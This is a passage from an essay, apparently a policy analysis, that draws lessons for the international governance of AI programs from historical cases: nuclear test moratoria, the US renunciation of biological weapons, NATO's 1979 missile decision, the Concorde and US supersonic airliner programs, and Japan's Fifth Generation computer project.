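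The US military remembered that the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, supported the treaty only if the government adopted four safeguards, and Kennedy accepted them in writing before the Senate voted. The government had to run an ambitious program of underground tests, keep modern laboratories to attract and retain scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect violations. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The treaty allowed any party to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

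The safeguards addressed Kennedy's complaint about scientists on stand-by, because underground testing gave them real work. The Nevada site hosted 928 tests, 100 of them atmospheric, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Most of the other 828 came after the treaty. Because testing continued underground, the treaty did little to slow the arms race. The promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests lasted longer than the need for it. Thirty years later Congress banned spending on that capability, and the ban remains in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2018).

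### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

The next Soviet halt shows that a rival may care little about a stop. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) describe how the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted all nuclear tests on August 6, 1985. The halt was to last until January 1, 1986, or longer if the United States also stopped testing. Gorbachev extended it several times without an American response, and it lasted about 19 months.

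At first the offer included no inspections. The two governments could monitor underground explosions with seismographs, but the Reagan administration did not consider that sufficient. In December 1985, according to TIME, Gorbachev offered to admit US inspectors to resolve questions about cheating if the United States joined the halt. Reagan instead proposed that Soviet experts come to Nevada to measure an American test, and the United States went on testing.

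Bidgood and Revill give several reasons for the refusal. American officials remembered how the first moratorium had ended, and Jack Matlock, who later became ambassador to Moscow, wrote that they were determined "never to be taken in again". The Soviet Union had nearly finished modernizing its missiles, while the United States was midway through its own program. Some US officials believed that Moscow had carried out an unusual number of tests just before it stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* quoted a British newsletter's account of the NATO view that the Soviets had already completed the tests they needed for two new missiles. Gorbachev also announced the halt publicly almost as soon as he told Reagan about it, which looked like propaganda to officials in Washington.

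A state that has just finished its tests gives up little by stopping, so a government seeking dominance would be willing to stop too. But distrust was only part of the reason the United States kept testing. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the country would have to keep testing as long as it depended on nuclear weapons for its security. The following August, a State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was not in the country's interests, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported. If the US government preferred testing to a mutual halt, the two countries were not playing an assurance game, and even complete confidence in Soviet sincerity would not have persuaded it to stop.

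The halt became harder to sustain as it went on. FBIS (1986), the US government's monitoring service for foreign media, noticed that Gorbachev was working unusually hard to justify the August extension to the Soviet public and suggested that he might face pressure to resume testing. That December, senior Soviet officials sent the party leadership a secret memo (Wilson Center, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, 1986). They counted 23 American tests during the halt and warned that further restraint might harm Soviet security. They recommended resuming tests after the first US test of 1987 and returning to the moratorium whenever the United States stopped testing. They also wanted to keep the number of tests near its earlier level to preserve the goodwill the halt had earned.

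A Soviet draft resolution held by the Wilson Center (1986) gave the defense ministry and a weapons commission one week to submit plans for the 1987 tests. The White House dismissed the Soviet announcement that testing would resume as irrelevant to US policy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-tests to resume*. The United States tested on February 3, 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on February 26, which showed that its test sites could still operate after a halt of a year and a half.

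Gorbachev got something in return, but slowly. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing, and in 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Two older treaties that limited the size of underground explosions took effect in 1990. Bidgood and Revill cite scholars who think that his persistence helped reduce Western suspicion. That is plausible, but the effect of his persistence is hard to separate from the effects of everything else he did in those years, such as releasing dissidents, loosening censorship and agreeing to remove the missiles at the center of NATO's 1979 decision.

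### The American law of 1992

Gorbachev announced another one-year halt in October 1991, as part of his answer to President George H.W. Bush's unilateral cuts in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had already gone a year without testing, and *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) dates the Soviet moratorium to 1990. France soon stopped testing too. This time the US Congress responded, and the physicist Frank von Hippel, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, credits the Soviet halt with prompting the bill that ended American testing.

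*Nuclear Testing Ban*, a vote record by the League of Conservation Voters, describes the version of the bill that the Senate passed 68 to 26 in August 1992. That version would stop all tests for nine months. Over the next three and a quarter years, the laboratories could carry out up to 15 tests, and only to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons. Testing would end after September 30, 1996, unless the former Soviet states tested after that date. The final law extended this exception to a test by any foreign state. Bush signed it in October 1992, but the laboratories carried out none of these tests because President Bill Clinton extended the pause.

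The end date gave negotiators in Geneva a reason to believe that the United States would stop testing. In 1996 Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed loosening it. In a letter in the Congressional Record, the Clinton administration warned that their amendment carried "a genuine risk of delaying or derailing" the talks on a global ban. The amendment failed, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on September 24, six days before the American deadline.

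Other countries responded unevenly. Russia kept its halt, and Britain had to stop because it tested in Nevada. France broke its own moratorium in 1995 with a final series of tests. China, which had tested far less than the United States, continued until July 1996. Former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz wrote in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz* (2022) that the law set a precedent that prompted other countries to stop. This gives the law too much credit, since Russia and France had stopped before Congress acted. His stronger point is that only North Korea has tested since 1998.

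The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. A worldwide network of stations can detect explosions large enough to matter for most weapons development but may miss the smallest. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US State Department has reported since 2019 that Russia conducted experiments that released some nuclear energy. The treaty has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

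India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006, so under the exception in the 1992 law, the ban on American tests no longer applies. Yet by August 2025 the United States had not carried out another nuclear explosion. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary said these would not involve nuclear explosions.

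Self-interest helps explain why the United States kept its halt on testing after the law no longer required it. The country has run more than a thousand tests and has better computers than its rivals, so it can maintain its weapons without explosions. One analyst cited by the Congressional Research Service argues that restarting tests would mainly help Russia and China catch up. A country that is ahead can want a mutual halt for reasons unrelated to trust. Its rivals know this, so they have less reason to see the halt as a sign of goodwill.

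The halt also lengthened the time needed to restart testing. In 1961 the United States needed ten days to resume underground testing. Since 1993 its goal has been to be ready to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision. A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that environmental and safety rules account for more of this time than technical work does, and the president could waive those rules in an emergency. To keep its scientists and their skills, the government pays for computer simulations and for experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. This work is the modern form of the 1963 safeguard on laboratories, with simulations in place of underground explosions. The government requested $4.2 billion for the relevant research program in its 2026 budget.

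### A stop that failed to reassure: biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons. He confined US research to defenses such as vaccines, ordered plans to dispose of the stockpile, and backed a British proposal for a treaty. The renunciation had no end date and did not depend on the Soviet Union doing the same. The United States then went further than most governments have to show that it had stopped. As Bidgood and Revill recount, it began to destroy its stocks in July 1971, under wide press coverage, and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility.

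Soviet diplomats had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but they moved toward the American position and accepted a separate biological one. It opened for signature in 1972 and did not provide for inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government secretly expanded its own program, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

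One explanation is that the Soviet military never believed Nixon. Senior Russian academics later told Western researchers that the military would have doubted American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. These doubts had some basis, because visitors to one converted building could not rule out a secret laboratory elsewhere, and vaccine research requires many of the same skills and germs as weapons research. A country with those skills can also restart a weapons program quickly.

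The United States also gave up less by sending this signal than it appeared to. Nixon's science advisers had found biological weapons slow, unreliable and of little use on the battlefield, and his government thought they added little to its nuclear deterrent. A government seeking dominance might have given them up too, much as Patell and Guest expect such a government to accept some of the disadvantages of promising restraint in AI.

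Some Soviet leaders may also have believed Nixon and seen a chance to get ahead in a field the Americans had left. They would then have preferred to race alone, and a more convincing American halt would only have made them more confident. The evidence doesn't settle which motive mattered more. Either way, the United States lost little by holding back alone, because it still had its nuclear weapons.

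## A deployment offered for trade: NATO's missile decision of 1979

Nixon asked for nothing in return when he gave up biological weapons. Ten years later, on December 12, 1979, NATO ministers decided to station 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, but offered to negotiate over them before they arrived. President Jimmy Carter had already stopped two other weapons without getting anything in return, and the Soviet reaction helps to show what NATO gained by seeking a trade.

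### Two weapons halted without an exchange

On June 30, 1977, Carter halted production of the B-1, a bomber designed to fly deep into the Soviet Union. According to Time's *Carter's Big Decision*, no president had cancelled so large a weapon so close to production. Carter did not tie the decision to Soviet behavior. The Michigan Daily's *Carter halts B-1 production* (1977) reported that his reasons were the plane's cost, the continued usefulness of the older B-52 bomber, and his faith in the cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead to its target. In *Dole Says Carter B-1 Decision Jeopardizes U.S. Security and SALT Position*, Senator Bob Dole (1977) called the decision a signal of weakness in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the U.S.-Soviet negotiations over long-range nuclear weapons.

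*Soviet Attitudes Toward Carter's 1977 Strategic Weapons Decisions* (Papp, 1978) traces how Soviet newspapers and broadcasts responded to Carter's halt of the B-1 bomber. Soviet commentators had expected him to approve it. They dismissed the halt as unimportant beside his decision to speed up the cruise missile, which had no close Soviet equivalent, and argued that the money saved would pay for other weapons. Papp warns that such sources mix real perceptions with propaganda, but this reading was reasonable because Carter had dropped one weapon in favor of another that worried Moscow more. The B-1 is therefore weak evidence of how a rival reacts when a country really gives something up.

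The neutron bomb is a better test. This small hydrogen warhead, for short-range rockets and artillery, was meant to kill Soviet tank crews with radiation while doing less damage to surrounding towns. On April 7, 1978, Carter deferred production and said that his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint in arms programs and troop deployments (*Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, 1978). He did not say how much restraint, or in which weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017), he had first decided not to produce the weapon at all, and switched to a deferral only after his stunned advisers objected.

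The Soviet news agency Tass called the deferral "mere tactics", as The Press' *Moscow* (1978) reported. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then promised not to build neutron bombs either. Carter replied in *The President's News Conference* (1978) that this had "no significance", because the Soviet Union had no use for a weapon against massed tanks. In a letter that January, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*, Brezhnev had already proposed that both sides renounce the weapon.

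The *CPSU CC Politburo Transcript, 27 April 1978*, a secret record of the Soviet leadership's discussion, shows that Soviet leaders thought the deferral deserved an answer. Brezhnev told his colleagues that he had used a meeting with the US secretary of state to tell Washington in advance about "our steps in response". But the answer they gave in public required them to give up almost nothing. They kept deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. Tass had said that the SS-20 had "no relation" to the neutron bomb.

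Both halts were short. President Ronald Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981 and ordered production of neutron warheads that August, though he kept them in storage in the United States. Restarting was fairly easy because testing of the bomber had continued and engineers had designed the new American battlefield warheads to become neutron weapons with one added component.

Moscow may also have learned that a Western weapons program could give way to public pressure. A CIA study of September 1977, quoted in InsideHook's *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago*, described a Soviet campaign against the neutron bomb that used every kind of media and many front organizations. In August 1977, Americans favored the weapon by 44% to 37%, but in 1978 nearly half opposed it. The Soviet campaign wasn't solely responsible for this shift, since American newspapers had started the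 controversy. But someone in Moscow could easily have concluded that such a campaign was worth trying again.

### What NATO decided

The communiqué from NATO (1979) announced plans to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with a single warhead. NATO would withdraw 1,000 older American warheads from Europe and fit the 572 new ones within the reduced total. The United States would also propose equal, verifiable limits on both sides' land-based missiles of this range. NATO had no such missiles yet, so equality meant either that NATO deployed some or that both sides had none.

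In its 1979 decision, NATO described a "commitment to deployments" as necessary for serious negotiations and said only that it would examine its needs in the light of concrete results. This was more cautious than the promise histories often describe, which was to cancel the missiles if the Soviet Union gave up its own. In the terms used for AI programs, the decision was an off-ramp that ended in a review, with no termination trigger.

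The decision was also nearly the opposite of a sunset clause, which lets a rival hope to get what it wants without offering anything in return. NATO would deploy the missiles if the negotiations achieved nothing, so the Soviet Union had to offer something to prevent the deployment.

That default depended on the governments of West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands all continuing to agree to host the missiles during the four years before they arrived. The Soviet Union could therefore try to wear down the missiles' supporters until late 1983.

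### From the decision to the treaty

At first the Soviet Union refused even preliminary talks unless NATO revoked its decision, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States Of America And The Union Of Soviet* (1987). By July 1980 it had dropped this condition, and preliminary talks began in Geneva that fall. Brezhnev publicly offered to stop deploying SS-20s aimed at Western Europe if NATO abandoned its plans, an offer that would have let him keep the missiles he already had. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the NATO missiles in European capitals.

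On November 18, 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s, a proposal known as the zero option. Many Western critics suspected he expected a refusal, because he was asking Moscow to scrap working missiles in exchange for some that didn't yet exist.

Moscow did refuse. On November 22, 1983, the West German parliament voted to accept the missiles, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. The two sides did not negotiate over these weapons in 1984, while deployment went ahead in West Germany, Italy and Britain. In January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to resume, and the talks reopened in March.

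| Positions, from the U.S. Department of State | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Zero on both sides | No new US missiles in Europe; a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft per side, counting British and French forces |
| Late 1985 | 140 launchers each in Europe, with cuts in Asia | Some US cruise missiles allowed; as many SS-20 warheads as the US, British and French total |
| October 1986 | 100 warheads each worldwide, none in Europe | The same |
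| July 1987 | Zero worldwide, including shorter-range missiles | The same |

Moscow still tied the agreement of October 1986 to other disputes until February 28, 1987, when it announced that it would accept a separate agreement on these missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on December 8. By May 1991 the two sides had eliminated 2,692 missiles. The summary in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles. Inspectors visited bases and watched the destruction, and the United States could monitor the gates of a Soviet missile factory for up to 13 years. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

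### Why the Soviet Union accepted

Supporters of the 1979 decision credit NATO's firmness. European Network Remembrance and Solidarity's *NATO's double-track decision* even calls the decision the beginning of the end of the Soviet Union's superpower status, because Soviet leaders could neither give up their missiles nor keep up with NATO's technology. The dates partly support this view. The Soviet Union left the talks over the deployments and agreed to return about 14 months later, while the deployments were still under way. Gorbachev's rise to power can't explain the return, since he took over only in March 1985. But the Soviet government had another reason to return, because the new talks also covered space weapons and it badly wanted to stop Reagan's plan for missile defenses in space.

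NATO's firmness explains the largest Soviet concessions less well, because they came in 1986 and 1987, when American missiles had been arriving since 1983 and the offer of zero was older still. Gorbachev stopped insisting on compensation for British and French weapons, accepted intrusive inspections, and gave up more than two missiles for every American one. The Center for History and New Media links his cuts to his commitment to reform and the weakness of the Soviet economy, and notes that in 1988 he began to reduce his forces without any matching American reduction. A leader willing to do that might have given up some SS-20s, though perhaps not all of them, even if NATO had had nothing to trade.

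The peace movement failed to stop the deployment. The protests may even have delayed Soviet concessions by encouraging Moscow to think that Western governments would give way. The movement more plausibly shaped the eventual deal. West German opponents of the missiles had called for a "zero solution" before Reagan did, and his proposal was partly meant to answer them. Because he had made it publicly, he would have found it awkward to refuse when Gorbachev accepted.

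The most plausible account is that NATO's missiles gave the West something to trade, and that Gorbachev was the first Soviet leader willing to accept the terms. Brezhnev and his two short-lived successors turned down the same offer. If the Soviet Union had kept choosing leaders like them, both sets of missiles might have stayed in place for many more years. Still, Moscow had answered the deferral of the neutron bomb in 1978 with only a promise that required no sacrifice, whereas in 1987 it gave up 1,846 of its own missiles to have the American ones removed.

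### The problem with bargaining chips

A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government builds at least partly to trade away. The term was already common in the debate over arms talks when Bresler and Gray (1977) examined it in *The bargaining chip and SALT*. The main objection to the practice is that it creates domestic opposition to the trade. A rival will make concessions only for a program that looks real, so the government has to sign contracts, hire people, include the weapon in its military plans and convince legislators that the country needs it. By the time the rival is ready to trade, the program has defenders who can use the government's own arguments against giving it up. Admitting from the start that the weapon is only a chip doesn't solve the problem, because the rival can then wait for the government to give it up anyway.

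The cruise missile fits this objection well. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, pressed a reluctant Pentagon to develop it, partly as something to trade. Four years later President Carter was relying on it in place of the B-1 bomber, and his government rejected a Soviet proposal that would have limited it.

Safeguard, an American system for shooting down incoming missiles, is harder to classify. Nixon proposed it in 1969, and it survived a tied vote in the Senate. Its supporters came to argue that the Soviet Union would negotiate seriously only if the United States was building something. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), Soviet leaders were baffled when Americans first suggested limiting defenses but were convinced by May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed that month, limited each country to two sites, and a later protocol reduced this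 to one.

Even after that trade, the United States finished its site in North Dakota at a cost of billions of dollars. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it deactivated the system's Sprint interceptors after a few months of service. Momentum kept the program going for about three years after the treaty had removed most of its purpose. This was wasteful, but it is a much smaller failure than never trading a bargaining chip at all.

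A program's defenders do not always win. Responsible Statecraft's *When Carter killed the B-1 Bomber* describes uniformed Air Force lobbyists and peace activists standing on opposite sides of the door to the House of Representatives in 1977, both urging members to end production. The Air Force wanted new bombers, but its lobbyists had to support the president's decision. The bomber returned four years later, so its opponents' victory did not last.

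A treaty doesn't prove that a bargaining chip worked, though defenders of chips can point to the treaties of 1972 and 1987. Scoville (1977) observed that governments easily agreed to ban nuclear weapons from outer space and the seabed because neither side wanted to put them there. The 1987 treaty was different, since both countries had deployed and paid for the missiles it covered. Papp, writing nine years before that treaty, thought that chips probably did make Soviet negotiators more flexible, whatever the Soviet press said, but that they could also set off new rounds of the arms race.

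Some people also opposed giving up the missiles in Europe, including General Bernard Rogers, NATO's military commander until 1987, but the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Reagan had set his terms six years earlier, and the Soviet Union was meeting them in full and conceding more than he had asked. The treaty also did not cover air- and sea-launched cruise missiles, so the American military lost only one version of the weapon that Kissinger had wanted to trade. A government that offered an AI program for trade, as some proposals for a US-China pacing deal would require, would struggle to set such clear terms, because inspectors can count missiles and watch crews destroy them but can't do the same with what researchers have learned.

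## Supersonic airliners: a treaty without an exit and a program that was cancelled

The argument that a rival can win by outlasting a program assumes that the prize is worth winning. In the 1960s, Britain and France began developing a supersonic airliner, the Concorde, while the United States paid Boeing to develop a larger and faster one. The treaty between Britain and France had no exit clause, which kept both governments in the program. The American program depended on yearly votes in Congress, which ended it in 1971. Britain and France had outlasted their strongest competitor, but they gained little from doing so.

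### Why the treaty had no exit

The treaty of November 29, 1962, which the British government published as *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963), has seven articles. Britain and France agreed to share the work, the spending and the sales revenue equally, under a standing committee of officials. No article mentions withdrawal, an expiry date or a review that could end the project. In July 1962 the draft had covered only further studies, for which the British Treasury would allow £50,000, but the final text covered designing and producing an aircraft.

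The treaty's lack of a termination clause was deliberate. Owen (2002), in *Concorde*, records a seminar at which former ministers, officials and engineers looked back on the project. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, said that her colleagues had found it extraordinary for a treaty between two countries to have no such clause, and learned that it had been left out because the French usually backed out. When an official asked Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who had done most of the negotiating, about the omission, he replied that nobody could begin so large a joint venture by planning for it to end.

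Others wanted to bind the British. Aubrey Jones, who proposed a joint aircraft to the French in 1959, was tired of the Treasury cancelling aircraft projects and thought a joint one would be harder to cancel. The seminar's chairman had heard secondhand that Julian Amery, who signed the treaty, boasted in private that leaving would cost more than any later government would pay. Amery's former private secretary doubted this, since Thorneycroft had done the groundwork and Amery was vain about the result.

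The worry about France had some basis, since the French withdrew from another joint aircraft project in 1967. The Spectator's *After the AFVG* (1967) still listed a lower risk of cancellation among the advantages of cooperation.

### The British attempt to leave

A Labour government took office in October 1964 and announced ten days later that it wanted to re-examine the project urgently, though it actually wanted to cancel it. The aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, heard of the plan only the day before the Cabinet discussed it, and then had to explain it in Paris. The French did not threaten to sue at the international court in The Hague, but they did not rule it out. The government's lawyers advised that Britain would lose and might owe about £200 million.

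That June, a briefing note held by The National Archives had put the aircraft's cost at £275 million or more. Britain's half of that sum would have been less than £140 million, so leaving looked more expensive than staying. *A Treaty too Far*, a history of the negotiations, describes the same calculation. In January 1965 the government announced that it would stand by the treaty.

Jenkins told Parliament in November 1964 that the treaty did not provide for indemnities if a country left, according to Hansard (1964), the record of debates. Britain stayed because it risked a lawsuit whose cost nobody could estimate with confidence. *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019) recounts that in 1969 the attorney general still saw a "fifty-fifty chance" of "unacceptable costs". A written exit with a stated fee would at least have let ministers compare the cost of leaving with the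 cost of staying.

Jenkins later heard hints, which he could not verify, that France would have let the project die if Britain had held out slightly longer. He thought a confidential approach could have led to "a quiet funeral". But a British official who knew his French counterparts well was sure that the French would have gone to court. If Jenkins was right, two governments with serious doubts kept building the aircraft partly because each thought the other was determined, which can happen when neither side has an agreed way to back down.

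British ministers kept looking for a way out of Concorde. One senior official recalled that the Cabinet considered cancellation every three to six months. Tony Benn, the technology minister, defended Concorde in public while seeking a tacit agreement that the program could end if development costs passed £600 million, according to The Independent's *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde*. Another former official wondered whether keeping options open had delayed the aircraft until most airlines had chosen the Boeing 747. Britain therefore hesitated in the way critics expect when a program can be cancelled, but it could not save money by cancelling.

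By early 1974, British and French officials had concluded that the market had virtually disappeared. That July, Prime Minister Harold Wilson and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing took 15 minutes to agree to finish 16 aircraft and build no more. In 1962, development had been estimated to cost £150–170 million. Owen puts the final cost to public funds at more than £1,700 million, of which British taxpayers paid about £880 million. Design changes, inflation and the devaluation of the pound explain much of the increase. A parliamentary committee also blamed the decision to go ahead in a single stage, with no break points at which Britain could have withdrawn.

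### How Congress ended the American program

President Kennedy announced the American supersonic transport on June 5, 1963, a day after the airline Pan American disclosed that it had taken options on Concordes. Bugos (1976), in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*, argues that without foreign competition the United States might have hesitated for some time. In April 1965, Britain cancelled a military aircraft whose engine program was helping to support Concorde's, and the Americans felt they could ease off somewhat. This is a small piece of evidence for the reassurance argument, though Britain cancelled the aircraft to save money, not to reassure anyone.

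Kennedy limited government spending to $750 million and wanted manufacturers to pay 25% of the cost. Within two weeks, four companies said they probably could not take part on those terms. Boeing later competed with Lockheed for the airframe contract, and General Electric with Pratt & Whitney for the engine contract. When Boeing and General Electric won on December 31, 1966, the government raised its share of the cost from 75% to 90% and also applied the new rate to the previous stage.

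Boeing had won the design competition largely because of a wing that could change its angle in flight. In October 1968 it dropped that wing and adopted a fixed one much like Lockheed's losing design. The expected price of each aircraft rose from $10–15 million in 1963 to $60–80 million in 1971.

Airlines had reserved 122 aircraft. They deposited $200,000 for each of the first 112, a total of $22.4 million, which the government promised to refund if the program ended early. They also put in $58.5 million of "risk" money, which was not refundable under their contracts.

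Senator William Proxmire tried repeatedly to cut the program's funding. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) covers these attempts, and Time's *How the SST Died* describes the decisive Senate vote of March 1971.

| Senate votes, from Bell and Time | For cutting or ending the money | Against |
|---|---|---|
| August 1966 | 31 | 58 |
| October 1967 | 19 | 54 |
| December 1969 | 22 | 58 |
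| December 1970 | 52 | 41 |
| March 1971 | 51 | 46 |
| May 1971 | 58 | 37 |

The House of Representatives turned against the aircraft on March 18, 1971, by 215 votes to 204 in the day's final count, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*. In May the House reversed itself and voted to use the closing-down money to continue the program, but the Senate refused. In December 1969 a rival would have seen a program backed by a majority of more than two to one, yet a year later the Senate had voted to end it.

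Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress to find out why the supersonic airliner program was cancelled. He concluded that neither the cost nor the environmental objections would have been enough alone. The environmental objections included the sonic boom, airport noise and possible damage to the ozone layer.

The United States had spent about $1 billion without producing an aircraft. Congress provided another $97.3 million to close the program, mostly to repay Boeing and General Electric for their share of the costs. The airlines got back their deposits and, after some debate, their risk money. Boeing expected to lay off about 7,000 people and General Electric 1,600, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Bid to save aviation jobs*. But Boeing's workforce in Seattle had already fallen from 101,000 in 1968 to 55,000 by the end of 1970, mainly because airlines could not afford its other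 jets. Only 4,800 jobs there depended on the supersonic aircraft in December 1970.

Bugos lists the government's uncertain commitment as one of five causes of the failure. Money sometimes arrived month by month, and companies lost confidence. The other causes were weak leadership, the cost-sharing rule, too little early research and the environmental opposition. Bugos proposed guaranteeing funding up to a milestone, perhaps three years away, but not beyond it. That would have protected the program from yearly votes while giving the government a chance to notice that the wing did not work.

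### What the rivals won

Sixteen airlines held reservations for 74 Concordes in 1967, but they had made them largely under competitive pressure, and the head of the British manufacturer called them "phoney orders". According to Owen, the cancellation of the American program made Concorde's prospects worse, even though it removed the aircraft's main competitor. A plausible reason is that airlines no longer had to fear that a competitor would buy the American model. Pan American and TWA dropped their options in January 1973, and the rest of the market collapsed.

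Only the British and French national airlines bought Concordes. They received 14 of the 16 production aircraft, in effect for nothing. British Airways paid for its first five, but in 1979 the government let it write off the cost in return for 80% of future surpluses, and there were none. In 1984 the airline paid £16.5 million for spare parts, took over the support costs and kept any later profits. Concorde eventually made an operating profit, but the two governments never recovered their development costs.

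The Soviet Union did no better with its Tu-144, which flew before either Western aircraft. A modified version caught fire in flight and made an emergency landing that killed several people, and the government soon grounded the type except for test flights, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*. The last passenger flight was in June 1978. Soviet leaders could keep the program going without winning a yearly vote in Congress, but that did not make the aircraft safe or useful.

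Many of the reasons Congress cancelled the American program also applied to Concorde, which survived. Concorde could not fly at supersonic speed over most land because of its sonic boom. New York's airport authority banned it in 1976, and flights there began only in November 1977, after four rounds in court. A rival that continues after a program is cancelled still faces the technology's problems. It stands to gain more if the program ended for local reasons, such as a change of government or an unrelated budget crisis.

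Britain and France were not waiting for the Americans to quit, so we can learn from their experience how much the prize was worth, but little about waiting as a strategy. Still, the size of the prize matters as much as the odds of winning it. In the worked example, where the rival loses 50 by waiting five years, a prize of 30 would leave it with a net loss even if the program were certain to close.

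People on both sides of the Atlantic overestimated the value of supersonic airliners, so a rival's enthusiasm was poor evidence of what the technology was worth. The British committee that recommended building one in 1959 expected a market of 150 to 500 aircraft. In 1971 the US treasury secretary predicted that an American model would improve the trade balance by up to $22 billion over 20 years. But Nick Gardner, who prepared the British cost estimates, said that no economic appraisal had ever given any chance of recovering the development money. The economist Paul Samuelson told senators that Concorde was a lemon and that the sums already spent on the American aircraft were no reason to spend more.

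### Airbus and the case for a larger prize

Sales may be the wrong measure of Concorde's success. Invention & Technology suggests that the prestige may have justified the cost, in Britain's case by erasing the memory of an earlier jet airliner that had failed. Defenders of Concorde also argue that it taught European companies to build aircraft together and so led to Airbus, now one of the world's two dominant makers of airliners. A British official remembered Toulouse before Concorde as huts on a flat field, and thought the French had used the project to acquire advanced technology. Toulouse later became the home of Airbus, and if Concorde made that possible, it was worth far more to France than it cost.

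The dates make this less convincing. France and Germany went ahead with Airbus in 1968, before Concorde had flown, and chose a large subsonic aircraft with a low cost per seat. They might have learned to cooperate by working on it, without building a supersonic one first.

Concorde may even have distracted Britain from Airbus, the project that succeeded. Sir Philip Jones, who ran Concorde for the government in the early 1970s, believed that the decision to go supersonic had pushed Airbus far down the list of priorities, although Britain was also spending heavily on engines. Britain left Airbus in 1969 but stayed in Concorde, which it could not leave. *Perfidious Albion*, a study of the Airbus withdrawal, describes how it led to accusations that Britain was an untrustworthy partner.

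Advanced AI could be far more valuable than a fast airliner. Passengers who could not fly on a supersonic aircraft took a slower one and arrived a few hours later, but a state without the best AI might fall behind in weapons, science and most industries. Software is also cheap to copy, whereas every Concorde was expensive to build. And a leader in AI could use its systems to develop better ones and extend its lead. The failure of supersonic airliners therefore does not show that outlasting a rival's AI program would be pointless.

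But a prize that large would also make the other government less likely to quit. Bugos contrasts the supersonic transport with the Apollo moon program, whose cost mattered little because most people saw it as an essential national goal. Legislators who saw AI the same way would probably renew a program at its sunset date, and a rival that had counted on its expiry would be wrong.

A termination trigger is different, because it can stop a program that everyone still values. The rival's gain then depends on why the program stopped. If the trigger was a danger in the technology, such as systems that developers could not control, a rival that carried on would face the same danger. If it was an accident caused by one laboratory's carelessness, the rival might avoid the mistake and take the lead.

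## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project: a national AI program with a fixed end

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason. Unlike Concorde and its American competitor, the project had a planned end, after ten years. It was also civilian, and its researchers published their results. If a time limit reassures rivals, or tempts them to wait until the program is over, the American and European reactions should show some sign of it.

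### The plan and the institute

Most computers of the time did arithmetic or handled records by following a programmer's instructions one at a time. MITI wanted machines that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge. It chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given "Aiko is Ken's mother" and "Yuki is Aiko's mother", plus a rule about grandmothers, the computer can conclude that Yuki is Ken's grandmother. Real problems need enormous numbers of such steps, so ICOT's *Aim of the Project* combined logic programming with parallel processing, which spreads the work over many processors at once.

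ICOT, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology, opened in Tokyo in April 1982 to run the project. Its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, came from MITI's electronics laboratory. The first stage, to 1984, covered basic tools and a single-processor machine, the second, to 1988, covered small parallel systems, and the third covered a full prototype. Tech Monitor reported that MITI would put about $240 million into the last stage. The prototype was supposed to have 1,000 processing nodes, interpret human speech and outperform the best conventional mainframes by a factor of 500. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts total spending at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

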